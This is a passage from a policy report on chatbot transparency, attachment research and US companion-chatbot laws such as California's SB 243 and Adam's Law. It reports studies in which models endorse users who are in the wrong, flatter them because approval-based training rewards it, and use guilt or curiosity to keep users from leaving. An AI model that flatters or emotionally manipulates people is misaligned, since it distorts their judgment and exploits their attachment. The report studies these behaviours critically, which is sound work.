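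Researchers at Stanford and other institutions have tried to measure how much companies disclose overall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, risks and a model's effects on society. The average was 40 out of 100, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, with 72, according to AIGazine. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each, and the Stanford HAI article reports that they shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

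The fall in the average score is hard to interpret because the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored some companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, so a high level of disclosure is technically possible, and Stanford HAI concludes that scores differ mostly because some companies choose to prioritise transparency more than others. This strengthens the case for a legal duty.

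A high score doesn't mean that users know when to distrust a chatbot. IBM earned credit partly for giving outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data, which is useful for research but doesn't help someone asking a chatbot about a rash. The index also dates quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and their developers have all released newer ones since.

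### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

A warning can also appear in the answer itself, where it is most likely to reach users when they need it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted such warnings in answers from models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked 500 medical questions and submitted 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays. The share of answers to the questions that carried a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025, and the share for images fell to about the same level.

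The researchers worry that people will overestimate how reliable the answers are. In *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, Morton quotes their argument that "even highly accurate models are not a substitute for professional medical advice".

According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, the study counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said the model was not qualified to give medical guidance. Advice to see a doctor did not count. If someone describes chest pain and the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance, the answer is recorded as having no disclaimer, although it is much more useful to him than a sentence about the model's qualifications. The study therefore shows that one kind of warning has nearly vanished, but it doesn't show that chatbots have stopped sending people to doctors.

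Providers may also have had decent reasons for the change. If a model attaches the same caution to a question about vitamin C as to one about a lump, people learn to skip it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make this complaint about mandated disclosure in general. Still, providers would have done better to keep the warning where the model is weak. A fall to 1% across mammograms and X-rays doesn't look like careful selection, and users can't tell whether a provider dropped the warnings because the answers improved or because people found the warnings annoying.

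### Laws against claiming professional competence

Several US states have taken a more direct approach to one kind of overstatement. They restrict chatbots that pass for licensed professionals, especially therapists.

Utah's HB 452, from 2025, covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide mental health therapy. Users must be told that the chatbot is AI before first use, again after a week's absence, and whenever they ask. The law also gives suppliers an unusual incentive to write down limitations. A supplier accused by the state of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it had already filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy, which is read mainly by the regulator, must set out the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and explain how licensed therapists took part in its development.

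Nevada went further in the same year with AB 406. It bars providers from stating or implying that an AI system can deliver professional mental health care, and from presenting it as a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. It also bars them from offering a system they have programmed to deliver such care. Each violation carries a fine of up to $15,000. Illinois's HB 1806 regulates therapy itself. Only licensed professionals may provide it in the state, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients therapeutically on its own. Fines are up to $10,000 per violation.

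California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the idea beyond mental health. It bars developers and deployers from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice, and lets health licensing boards enforce the ban. For example, a chatbot may explain what a blood test result usually means, but not under the name "Dr. Chen, MD".

The difference between banning a claim and banning a service matters most when a product carries a disclaimer. Suppose a companion app offers a character who runs weekly sessions for depression, with a notice that the character is an AI and not a therapist. The disclaimer might be enough in California, where the offence is implying a licence. It would probably not be enough in Illinois if the sessions amount to therapy. Illinois allows self-help material and peer support, so a court may have to decide whether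 a sympathetic conversation counts as treatment. General assistants will be the hardest cases because they weren't designed as therapists, but users still tell them about their depression.

Laws of this kind are easier to enforce than a duty to publish error rates, because an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it has a medical licence and save the reply. They remove a false reason for trust, but a chatbot that correctly denies being a doctor can still recommend the wrong dose in the same confident tone, and users can't tell from the denial how likely that is.

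## Which design choices make people attached to a chatbot?

Attachment develops over weeks and depends on the user as well as the chatbot, so it can't be seen in a single reply the way a wrong answer can. Surveys like Gallup's can't show whether a design choice causes attachment. Randomised trials can, because researchers assign people by chance to different versions of a chatbot and compare the groups. Researchers have run such trials on flattery, simulated feelings, memory and how a chatbot replies when the user says goodbye. They know much less about unprompted messages and reward schemes.

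Attachment also differs from engagement, which providers can measure much more easily. A student may use ChatGPT for three hours before an exam and not care if she never uses it again. Someone who sends a companion app ten messages a day may spend less time chatting but grieve when the company withdraws it.

### Flattery and agreement

Most people enjoy hearing that they are right. A friend who knows both sides of a quarrel may spoil that pleasure, but a chatbot gets only the user's side and is available at midnight. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

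- On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. The figure seems to be in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87% against 39% for people.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

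In the study, models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. According to a summary by Stanford (2026), that figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts, so it doesn't measure how much more often models endorse harmful conduct.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how endorsement affects people. In their most realistic experiment, 800 US adults recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. People who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher.

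In another experiment, the researchers also varied the model's tone. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how people judged the conflict, so a provider that disclosed only its chatbot's friendly manner would leave out what had changed people's minds.

These findings are causal, but they come from single sessions. The comparison used a disapproving model rather than a neutral one, because people often read even neutral replies as approval. Intending to return to a chatbot is also much weaker than depending on it emotionally.

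*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

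### How training on approval produces flattery

A model can learn to flatter even if nobody at the company wants it to. After pretraining, developers commonly show people two replies to the same question and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will like. Then they adjust the chatbot so its replies score highly. If raters slightly prefer agreement to correction, replies that agree will score slightly higher.

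A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose people choose the more flattering of two equally accurate replies 55% of the time. In the usual formula, the difference in reward between the two replies is d = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training fully succeeds, it changes the chatbot's odds of flattering as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting far from its earlier behavior. If the odds of flattery start out even and β is 0.05, they rise to about 55 to 1. The chatbot would then flatter about 98% of the time, although raters preferred flattery only 55% of the time. Real training rarely goes this far, and raters reward other qualities too, but it still pushes the chatbot toward flattery.

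Approval from ordinary users can have a similar effect, as OpenAI concluded after withdrawing its overly flattering April 2025 update. Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little commercial reason to reduce flattery, because people trust a flattering model more and are more willing to use it again.

A law that only requires companies to list a chatbot's design features would not cover its tendency to flatter. A company that adds a login streak can describe that decision, but a tendency to flatter may appear in no design document, and the engineers could truthfully say that they never asked for it. To disclose it, the provider has to measure it, for example by counting how often the model endorses users whom most people would consider wrong, and repeat the test whenever it retrains the model.

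### Simulated feelings and a stable persona

When a chatbot writes "I missed you", people tend to respond as they would to a person, even if they know it is software. If it also confides something about itself, they may confide something in return. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested several such behaviors together, including simulated emotion, humor, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

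The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it in different amounts. This technique, called a steering vector, gave them five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very affectionate. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

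On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood than people who used the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. They didn't find the model any more helpful. The warmer versions were rated 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer that collects ratings after single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

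Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about the roughly 23% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who received a warmer version instead of a colder one, roughly one more person fell into this group. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11. The trial measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is not enough to diagnose dependence.

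People became most attached to a moderately affectionate chatbot, because the most affectionate version put them off. A company that toned down a gushing companion after complaints could therefore make people more attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less affectionate than the version that produced the most attachment.

A stable persona probably builds attachment more slowly. Users can only form expectations of a character that behaves much the same from one week to the next. The British trial combined personality with simulated feelings, so it can't isolate the persona's effect. The other evidence comes from cases where continuity broke down. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, analysed 14,081 comments from Replika forums between 2017 and the end of 2020. They concluded that errors, including lost progress and replies that ignored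 the context, reduced users' feelings of intimacy. Members of a fan forum aren't typical users, and the software was much cruder than today's, but the reaction to Replika's 2023 personality change is consistent with this finding.

### Persistent memory

Memory could create attachment in two ways. If a chatbot asks a student how yesterday's exam went, she may feel that someone cares about her. Memory also makes it harder to switch, since a competitor's product would have no information about her. This can keep her using the chatbot even if she feels nothing for it.

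Kirk and colleagues also tested memory by giving only some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory at 84 out of 100 with access to those conversations and 33 without it. Memory had mostly no effect on attachment and none on wellbeing, but it moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

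One possible reason is that warmth makes people feel remembered even when they aren't. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points more personalised. A month of short chats may also be too little for shared history to matter, so the trial can't rule out stronger effects over years. Still, it is the best experiment so far, and it suggests that simulated affection matters more than memory, which weakens the case for capping memory in emotional conversations.

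### Unprompted messages and rewards

An unprompted message reaches people while they are doing something else. If a student's phone lights up with "How did your presentation go?", the message reminds her to open the app, like any notification, but it also looks like concern. A login streak gives her a reason to return even when she has nothing to discuss, because skipping an evening after 40 days in a row means losing something she has built.

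These mechanisms are plausible, but researchers have hardly tested them in chatbots. Outsiders would have to run accounts for weeks and record when notifications arrive, and they still wouldn't know how many users came back because of the notifications. The provider could find out by turning notifications off for a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users return.

However, return visits wouldn't be enough to show attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A habit of playing word games doesn't imply emotional attachment to them, so a provider would need to report what users feel as well as how often they return.

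### Resistance at the farewell

Many people say goodbye to chatbots. At the end of the British trial, 44% of participants chose to, even though it took extra time. A goodbye signals to the system that the user is about to leave, and ignoring a reply feels impolite.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user in the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used no such tactics in any of its 200 replies.

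The audit measured the apps' behavior, not its effects on real users. It also can't show whether the companies intended these replies, which might instead come from the model's training text or from whoever wrote the character.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people in an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to groups, and Jessie's reply to the goodbye depended on the group.

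| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 |

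All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye, by 0.38 to 1.02 standard deviations, which is a moderate to large effect. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write more in response to every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that looked only at message counts would record these people as highly engaged.

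The experiment shows that such replies make people stay for another minute or so after one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but not that they cause attachment. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. A company that judges its farewells by session length might therefore keep a reply that it would drop if it measured how many users remained after three months.

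### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

Some attachment to chatbots might be acceptable if they made people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that they do. The published version (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that daily use also helped over a week, but that the benefit was temporary. These were controlled experiments, so the chatbot probably caused the short-term relief.

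Later trials have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

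The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found that regular personal conversations with AI were harmful. French adults were asked to hold at least one a day for 28 days, using an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants in all (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, showed more signs of depression and ate more dinners alone. A trial this large can detect very small changes, so the direction of these results is more certain than their importance.

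Participants in the French trial were also told to talk to a chatbot, which may affect people differently from wanting to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had preferred a human.

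*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The trial assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With only about 109 people in each of the nine combinations, the trial could have missed small effects. People who used the chatbot more reported worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation.

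In what appears to be a further analysis of this trial, Shi and colleagues found that personal conversations, but not non-personal ones, shifted people's preferences away from talking to humans and towards talking to AI. A chatbot may therefore change where people turn for support before it measurably affects how lonely they are.

Studies that follow people for longer have found worse outcomes, but they are observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Using the chatbot for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with others. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking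 countries in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to make them lonelier.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of a design choice from the effect of using a chatbot at all. Using a warmer model rather than a colder one for a month made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. Simulated affection does cause attachment, but nobody has yet shown that this attachment harms the average adult within a month. Vulnerable people may respond differently, and a trial of the general population would include too few of them to tell.

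### Testing a chatbot against a design code

Regulators can measure what a chatbot does before there is proof of harm. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a design code for this purpose, written with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. Its three principles are that a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with one another, and not prolong conversations beyond what the user wants. The requirements under each principle rule out behavior such as unsolicited flattery, invented personal experiences and hooks that encourage another visit.

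The test is built from real conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. A series of AI models found opening messages that had drawn a reply in breach of the code. The test uses 322 of these and 647 rewritten messages, which human readers couldn't reliably distinguish from real ones. Each message is paired with the requirements that earlier models violated when answering it, for a total of 3,147 checks. The model being tested answers each message once, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the replies. Using a judge from OpenAI or Google barely changed the ranking.

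Among 26 models, xAI's Grok-4.7 violated the fewest checks (13.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra (19.2%). Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, violated 67.3%, so a company can greatly reduce these behaviors in a short time. Extra reasoning time didn't help in the one Claude model on which researchers tested it.

As with accuracy figures, the average hides large differences, in this case between requirements. When a user seemed to treat the chatbot as a real person, even Grok-4.7 failed to say it was an AI in 53% of the relevant checks. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16 points worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on the same requirement.

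These percentages don't measure how often models break the code in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that earlier models had handled badly. A violation also doesn't prove harm, and the code lets informed adults ask for some of these behaviors, such as role-play. Huang and colleagues also tested 229 longer conversations, which they have kept private so that developers can't train on them. Grok-4.7 broke at least one requirement in 39% of these conversations. The test can't cover the parts of the code on excessive notifications and time limits, because they concern the whole product rather than its replies.

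### What providers have published

In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. It then added this kind of test to its system cards, starting with GPT-5.1. The score measures how the model replies to people who may already be dependent, but not how many people became dependent or which features contributed.

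In June 2025, Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Users' messages tended to become slightly more positive as these conversations went on. That is compatible with the short-term relief in De Freitas's experiments, but it doesn't show whether people felt better the next day or came to need the conversations.

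OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of attachment, while Anthropic counted conversations on certain subjects. A few heavy users can account for a large share of conversations. Each company also chose its own definitions, and outsiders can't check how well its automated systems apply them.

None of the large providers appears to have published its internal retention tests, which compare how many users return with and without a feature. Such tests could show whether memory creates attachment over years, even though it did not within a month, or whether unprompted messages mainly bring back people who are already struggling to stop. Companies also haven't said how many users they count as dependent after six months, or what they do when a change increases both return visits and signs of distress. OpenAI gave outside researchers access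 to conversation data for the trial with MIT, so it can share such evidence.

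## How have US lawmakers drafted rules for companion chatbots?

US states began by requiring companies to tell users they aren't talking to a person, a much simpler disclosure than retention tests. New York's law, which requires this notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Companies must also detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct the user to crisis services.

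California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. For adults, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the notice only if the chatbot would mislead "a reasonable person", and it doesn't set a time for the notice or require the operator to repeat it.

New York's rule is easier to enforce because an investigator can open the app and wait for the notice. In California, the operator first judges whether a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and an app called "My AI Girlfriend" could argue that its name prevents any confusion. California's condition also addresses a mistake that many companion users don't make. A 2026 committee analysis by the California Legislature quotes research on users who know, when they reflect on it, that a companion isn't a real person, but still respond to it emotionally.

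### How often the notices appear

The average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the service, according to figures in a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature. Someone who spent those two hours in one conversation would see New York's opening notice but not its three-hour reminder. Washington's 2026 law sets an hourly interval for minors, so a teenager there would see a reminder halfway through. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would set an interval of 30 minutes, as would the two Virginia bills that went to JCOTS for study.

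SB 243's three-hour reminder could reach the heaviest users, whose usage an average doesn't show. But the law applies the interval to "continuing" interactions without defining "continuing", so a teenager who chats for 40 minutes six times a day, or four hours in total, may never get a reminder.

The rules also differ in who must receive a notice and why.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Timing | Audience |
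|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | Any companion interaction | The chatbot is not human | At the start, then at least every three hours | All users |
| California SB 243, identity | A reasonable person would think it was human | The chatbot is artificial | Not fixed | Users of that chatbot |
| California SB 243, minors (until the end of 2026) | The operator knows the user is a minor | The chatbot is artificial; take a break | Reminder at least every three hours | Known minors |
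| California SB 243, suitability | None | Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Not fixed | All users |
| California SB 1119 (from July 2027) | The operator allows children | The chatbot is AI | "Periodically" in long interactions | Children, or everyone if the operator doesn't check ages |
| Washington, 2026 law | The user is a minor | The chatbot is not human | At least hourly | Minors |
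| GUARD Act, as introduced | Any chatbot conversation | The chatbot is not human | At the start, then every 30 minutes | All users |
| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | The user is a minor, or the operator hasn't checked | No new notice; bars twelve kinds of feature | At any point in an interaction | Minors and users of unknown age |

### What SB 243 lost before it passed

SB 243 could have given users and the public much more. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that it began as a bill about minors. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, then extended it to everyone. By April 2025 it required that all users get the same notices as under New York's law, at the start and every three hours. The California Legislature's analysis of that version also describes two stronger measures.

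The bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or after an inconsistent number of actions. If a companion sends a new photo of itself after three messages one day and after thirty the next, the user has a reason to keep going, like someone at a slot machine, because the next message might bring another photo. The same clause covered anything that encouraged more engagement or usage.

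The bill would also have required regular outside audits of operators. By July, the draft called for independent auditors and a free public summary of the results. Parents and journalists would have learned from even a short summary whether an outside auditor thought the operator was keeping unpredictable rewards out of its product.

On 4 September, six days before the Assembly voted, amendments removed the reward limit and the audits. According to the floor analysis in California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), they also limited the identity notice to cases where users would be misled and the three-hour reminder to users the operator knows are minors. They exempted smart speakers and some video game characters. The California Legislature's final Senate analysis describes the amended bill's requirements as significantly narrower.

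Lawmakers also made a less noticeable change to what operators must report about suicide. The July version would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The enacted law instead requires them to report their protocols and the number of crisis referrals. If a chatbot raised suicide with 500 users and referred none of them to a crisis line, its operator would have reported 500 instances under the July version but would report zero referrals under the enacted law.

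The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its support for the amended bill in *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), warning that it could give parents "a false sense of protection". Its concern about audits had merit, because under SB 243 as enacted, the public must rely on what operators report about themselves.

The reward limit is harder to defend as drafted. A tutoring chatbot that ends an explanation with "Want to try a harder one?" encourages more usage, so the clause might have covered it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected to the clause on free speech grounds and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. Researchers have hardly tested reward schemes in chatbots, so legislators had little evidence to answer the objection with. That was a reason to keep the audits, which could have produced some.

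### From a veto to Adam's Law

California's legislature passed a tougher bill, AB 1064, the same year. The original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and made developers classify their systems by potential harm, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the narrower version that passed because he thought it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

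The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Child safety groups criticised both the measure and the idea of an AI company helping to write it, and the sponsors halted the effort. Padilla's SB 1119 built on the same framework. A parallel bill did too, but its supporters set it aside on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026). Newsom signed SB 1119 as Adam's Law on 10 September 2026.

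The act keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that allow children must turn off memory and push notifications by default, and limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

They must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing a number of things with children, including:

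- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child should return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

The list covers much of what the experiments on attachment tested, such as simulated feelings. It also covers some of the tactics companion apps use when people say goodbye.

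### What operators must write down, and who can read it

Adam's Law creates three kinds of document about a chatbot's safety. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the operator receives the fullest information.

From July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. The assessment has to summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm" to children and describe the methods. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it has to justify running no other tests. It must also document what it did to reduce the risks it found. But the act doesn't require the operator to publish the assessment or routinely file it with the state.

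The definition of harm narrows the assessment further, because emotional harm counts only if it is "severe and reasonably foreseeable" for a reasonable child. For example, an operator might find that 13-year-olds return twice as often when its chatbot praises them, and that some have trouble stopping. It could leave this finding out of the assessment unless it considers the harm severe.

Operators must publish a child safety policy on their websites. It must explain how the design prevents covered harms and how the operator complies with the limits on romance, flattery and emotional reliance, but a "high-level description" is enough. "We train our chatbot to avoid excessive praise and test it before release" might satisfy the requirement on flattery, but a parent who read it would not learn what the operator had found out about 13-year-olds. An operator that excludes children has to describe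 only how it checks ages.

The third document is an audit report. Operators must have their first independent audit by 2029, another every two years, and an extra one before any major change that increases the risk to children. The auditor can see the documentation needed to judge compliance. The operator must send the attorney general a summary that covers its safeguards and how it tested them, and post a "high-level summary" of the results online. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, but it stays confidential.

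Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, which did worse than general assistants in the study of mental health emergencies that JCOTS cites. It may therefore delay audits where they would be most useful.

### What changed between June and September

Senator Padilla's office quoted Assemblymember Buffy Wicks as saying that legislators had "negotiated for months with stakeholders". The June 2026 draft shows some of the changes from that period.

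| Subject | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Must consider data from actual use | Covers evaluations before release; no mention of usage data |
| Memory | Deletes chats within 48 hours unless a parent consents to memory | Memory off by default; users aged 16 and 17 can continue stored chats |
| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off by default at all times |
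| Alerting parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | After an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the operator offers direct access to a crisis line instead |
| Simulated romance | Not among the listed limits | Reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, from 2029 |
| Use of audit results | Annual public report by the attorney general; data for researchers | Neither |
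| Incidents reported to an operator | Outsiders can submit reports and read other people's | Outsiders can submit reports |

Legislators mostly strengthened the limits on features, as advocates had asked, and reduced what outsiders could find out. Some advocates wanted an explicit ban on simulated intimacy, and the committee suggested that Padilla consider aligning his bill with one recently passed in New York.

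The most important change is probably that the enacted text lets operators choose whether to examine usage data, which the draft would have required. Attachment develops over weeks, so a test before release can detect a chatbot that tells a child "I love you" but can't show whether children later become dependent on it. Operators will normally have data from earlier versions that could help them learn this.

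### From "sycophantic" to "excessive praise or flattery"

The June draft also defined a response as "sycophantic" if it validated what users wanted "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". If the response would probably also substantially damage the user's autonomy or choices, it was "excessively sycophantic" and therefore prohibited with children. The enacted law contains neither definition and instead requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

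The new wording is easier to apply because anyone can judge a chatbot's reply by reading the transcript. If a child writes two lines of a story and the chatbot compares her to Shakespeare, the praise is disproportionate. Under the earlier draft, an investigator would have had to show from the company's own data that such replies served mainly to increase engagement.

That requirement would also have given operators a reason to find out whether validation kept children talking. They have much less reason to do so under the enacted wording, which lets them judge praise without measuring its effects.

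Validation also differs from praise. Suppose a 14-year-old has quarrelled with her best friend, and the chatbot replies, "You're right, and it makes sense to cut her off." The reply contains no compliment, so the enacted wording probably doesn't cover it. The draft might have covered it if such replies increased engagement and impaired her judgment. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, this kind of endorsement, rather than a warm tone, made people less willing to repair a relationship. California's enacted rule is easier to enforce than the draft, but it targets praise, which is less harmful than validation.

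### Six months without the notices to minors

Adam's Law repeals the part of SB 243 that protects users whom an operator knows to be minors. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most of its new duties starting on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026). The repeal has no later date, so it takes effect in January, but the section containing the replacement notices does not start until July.

This leaves a gap from 1 January to 30 June 2027, when California's chatbot laws won't require operators to tell every known minor that she is talking to AI or remind her every three hours to take a break. SB 243's duty to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions also won't apply during that period. Operators must still give an identity notice where a reasonable person would be misled, maintain a suicide protocol and display the general warning that companion chatbots may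 not suit some minors.

The new duty to determine ages starts in January, but the protections it triggers don't apply until July, so the gap remains. An operator could know in February that a user is 13 and still have no duty to remind her that the chatbot isn't human.

Another bill by Padilla would have kept the notices and tightened the rule on sexual material. Legislators moved it to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026). The gap looks more like an oversight than a decision, since Padilla meant both bills to increase protection for minors. Operators that already show the notices have little reason to remove them for six months, so the gap may not matter much, though a new companion app that launches in January wouldn't have to add them.

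The notices that return in July will be less specific. They must use language suited to a child and recur "periodically during extended interactions", with no maximum interval. Most children won't need a three-hour reminder because sessions are limited to one hour by default. If a parent lifts that limit, the operator decides how often the notices appear.

### New York's twelve barred features

New York took a different route with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets out twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. Eight concern the way a chatbot presents itself or builds a relationship:

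- suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting replies as its own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
- using health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
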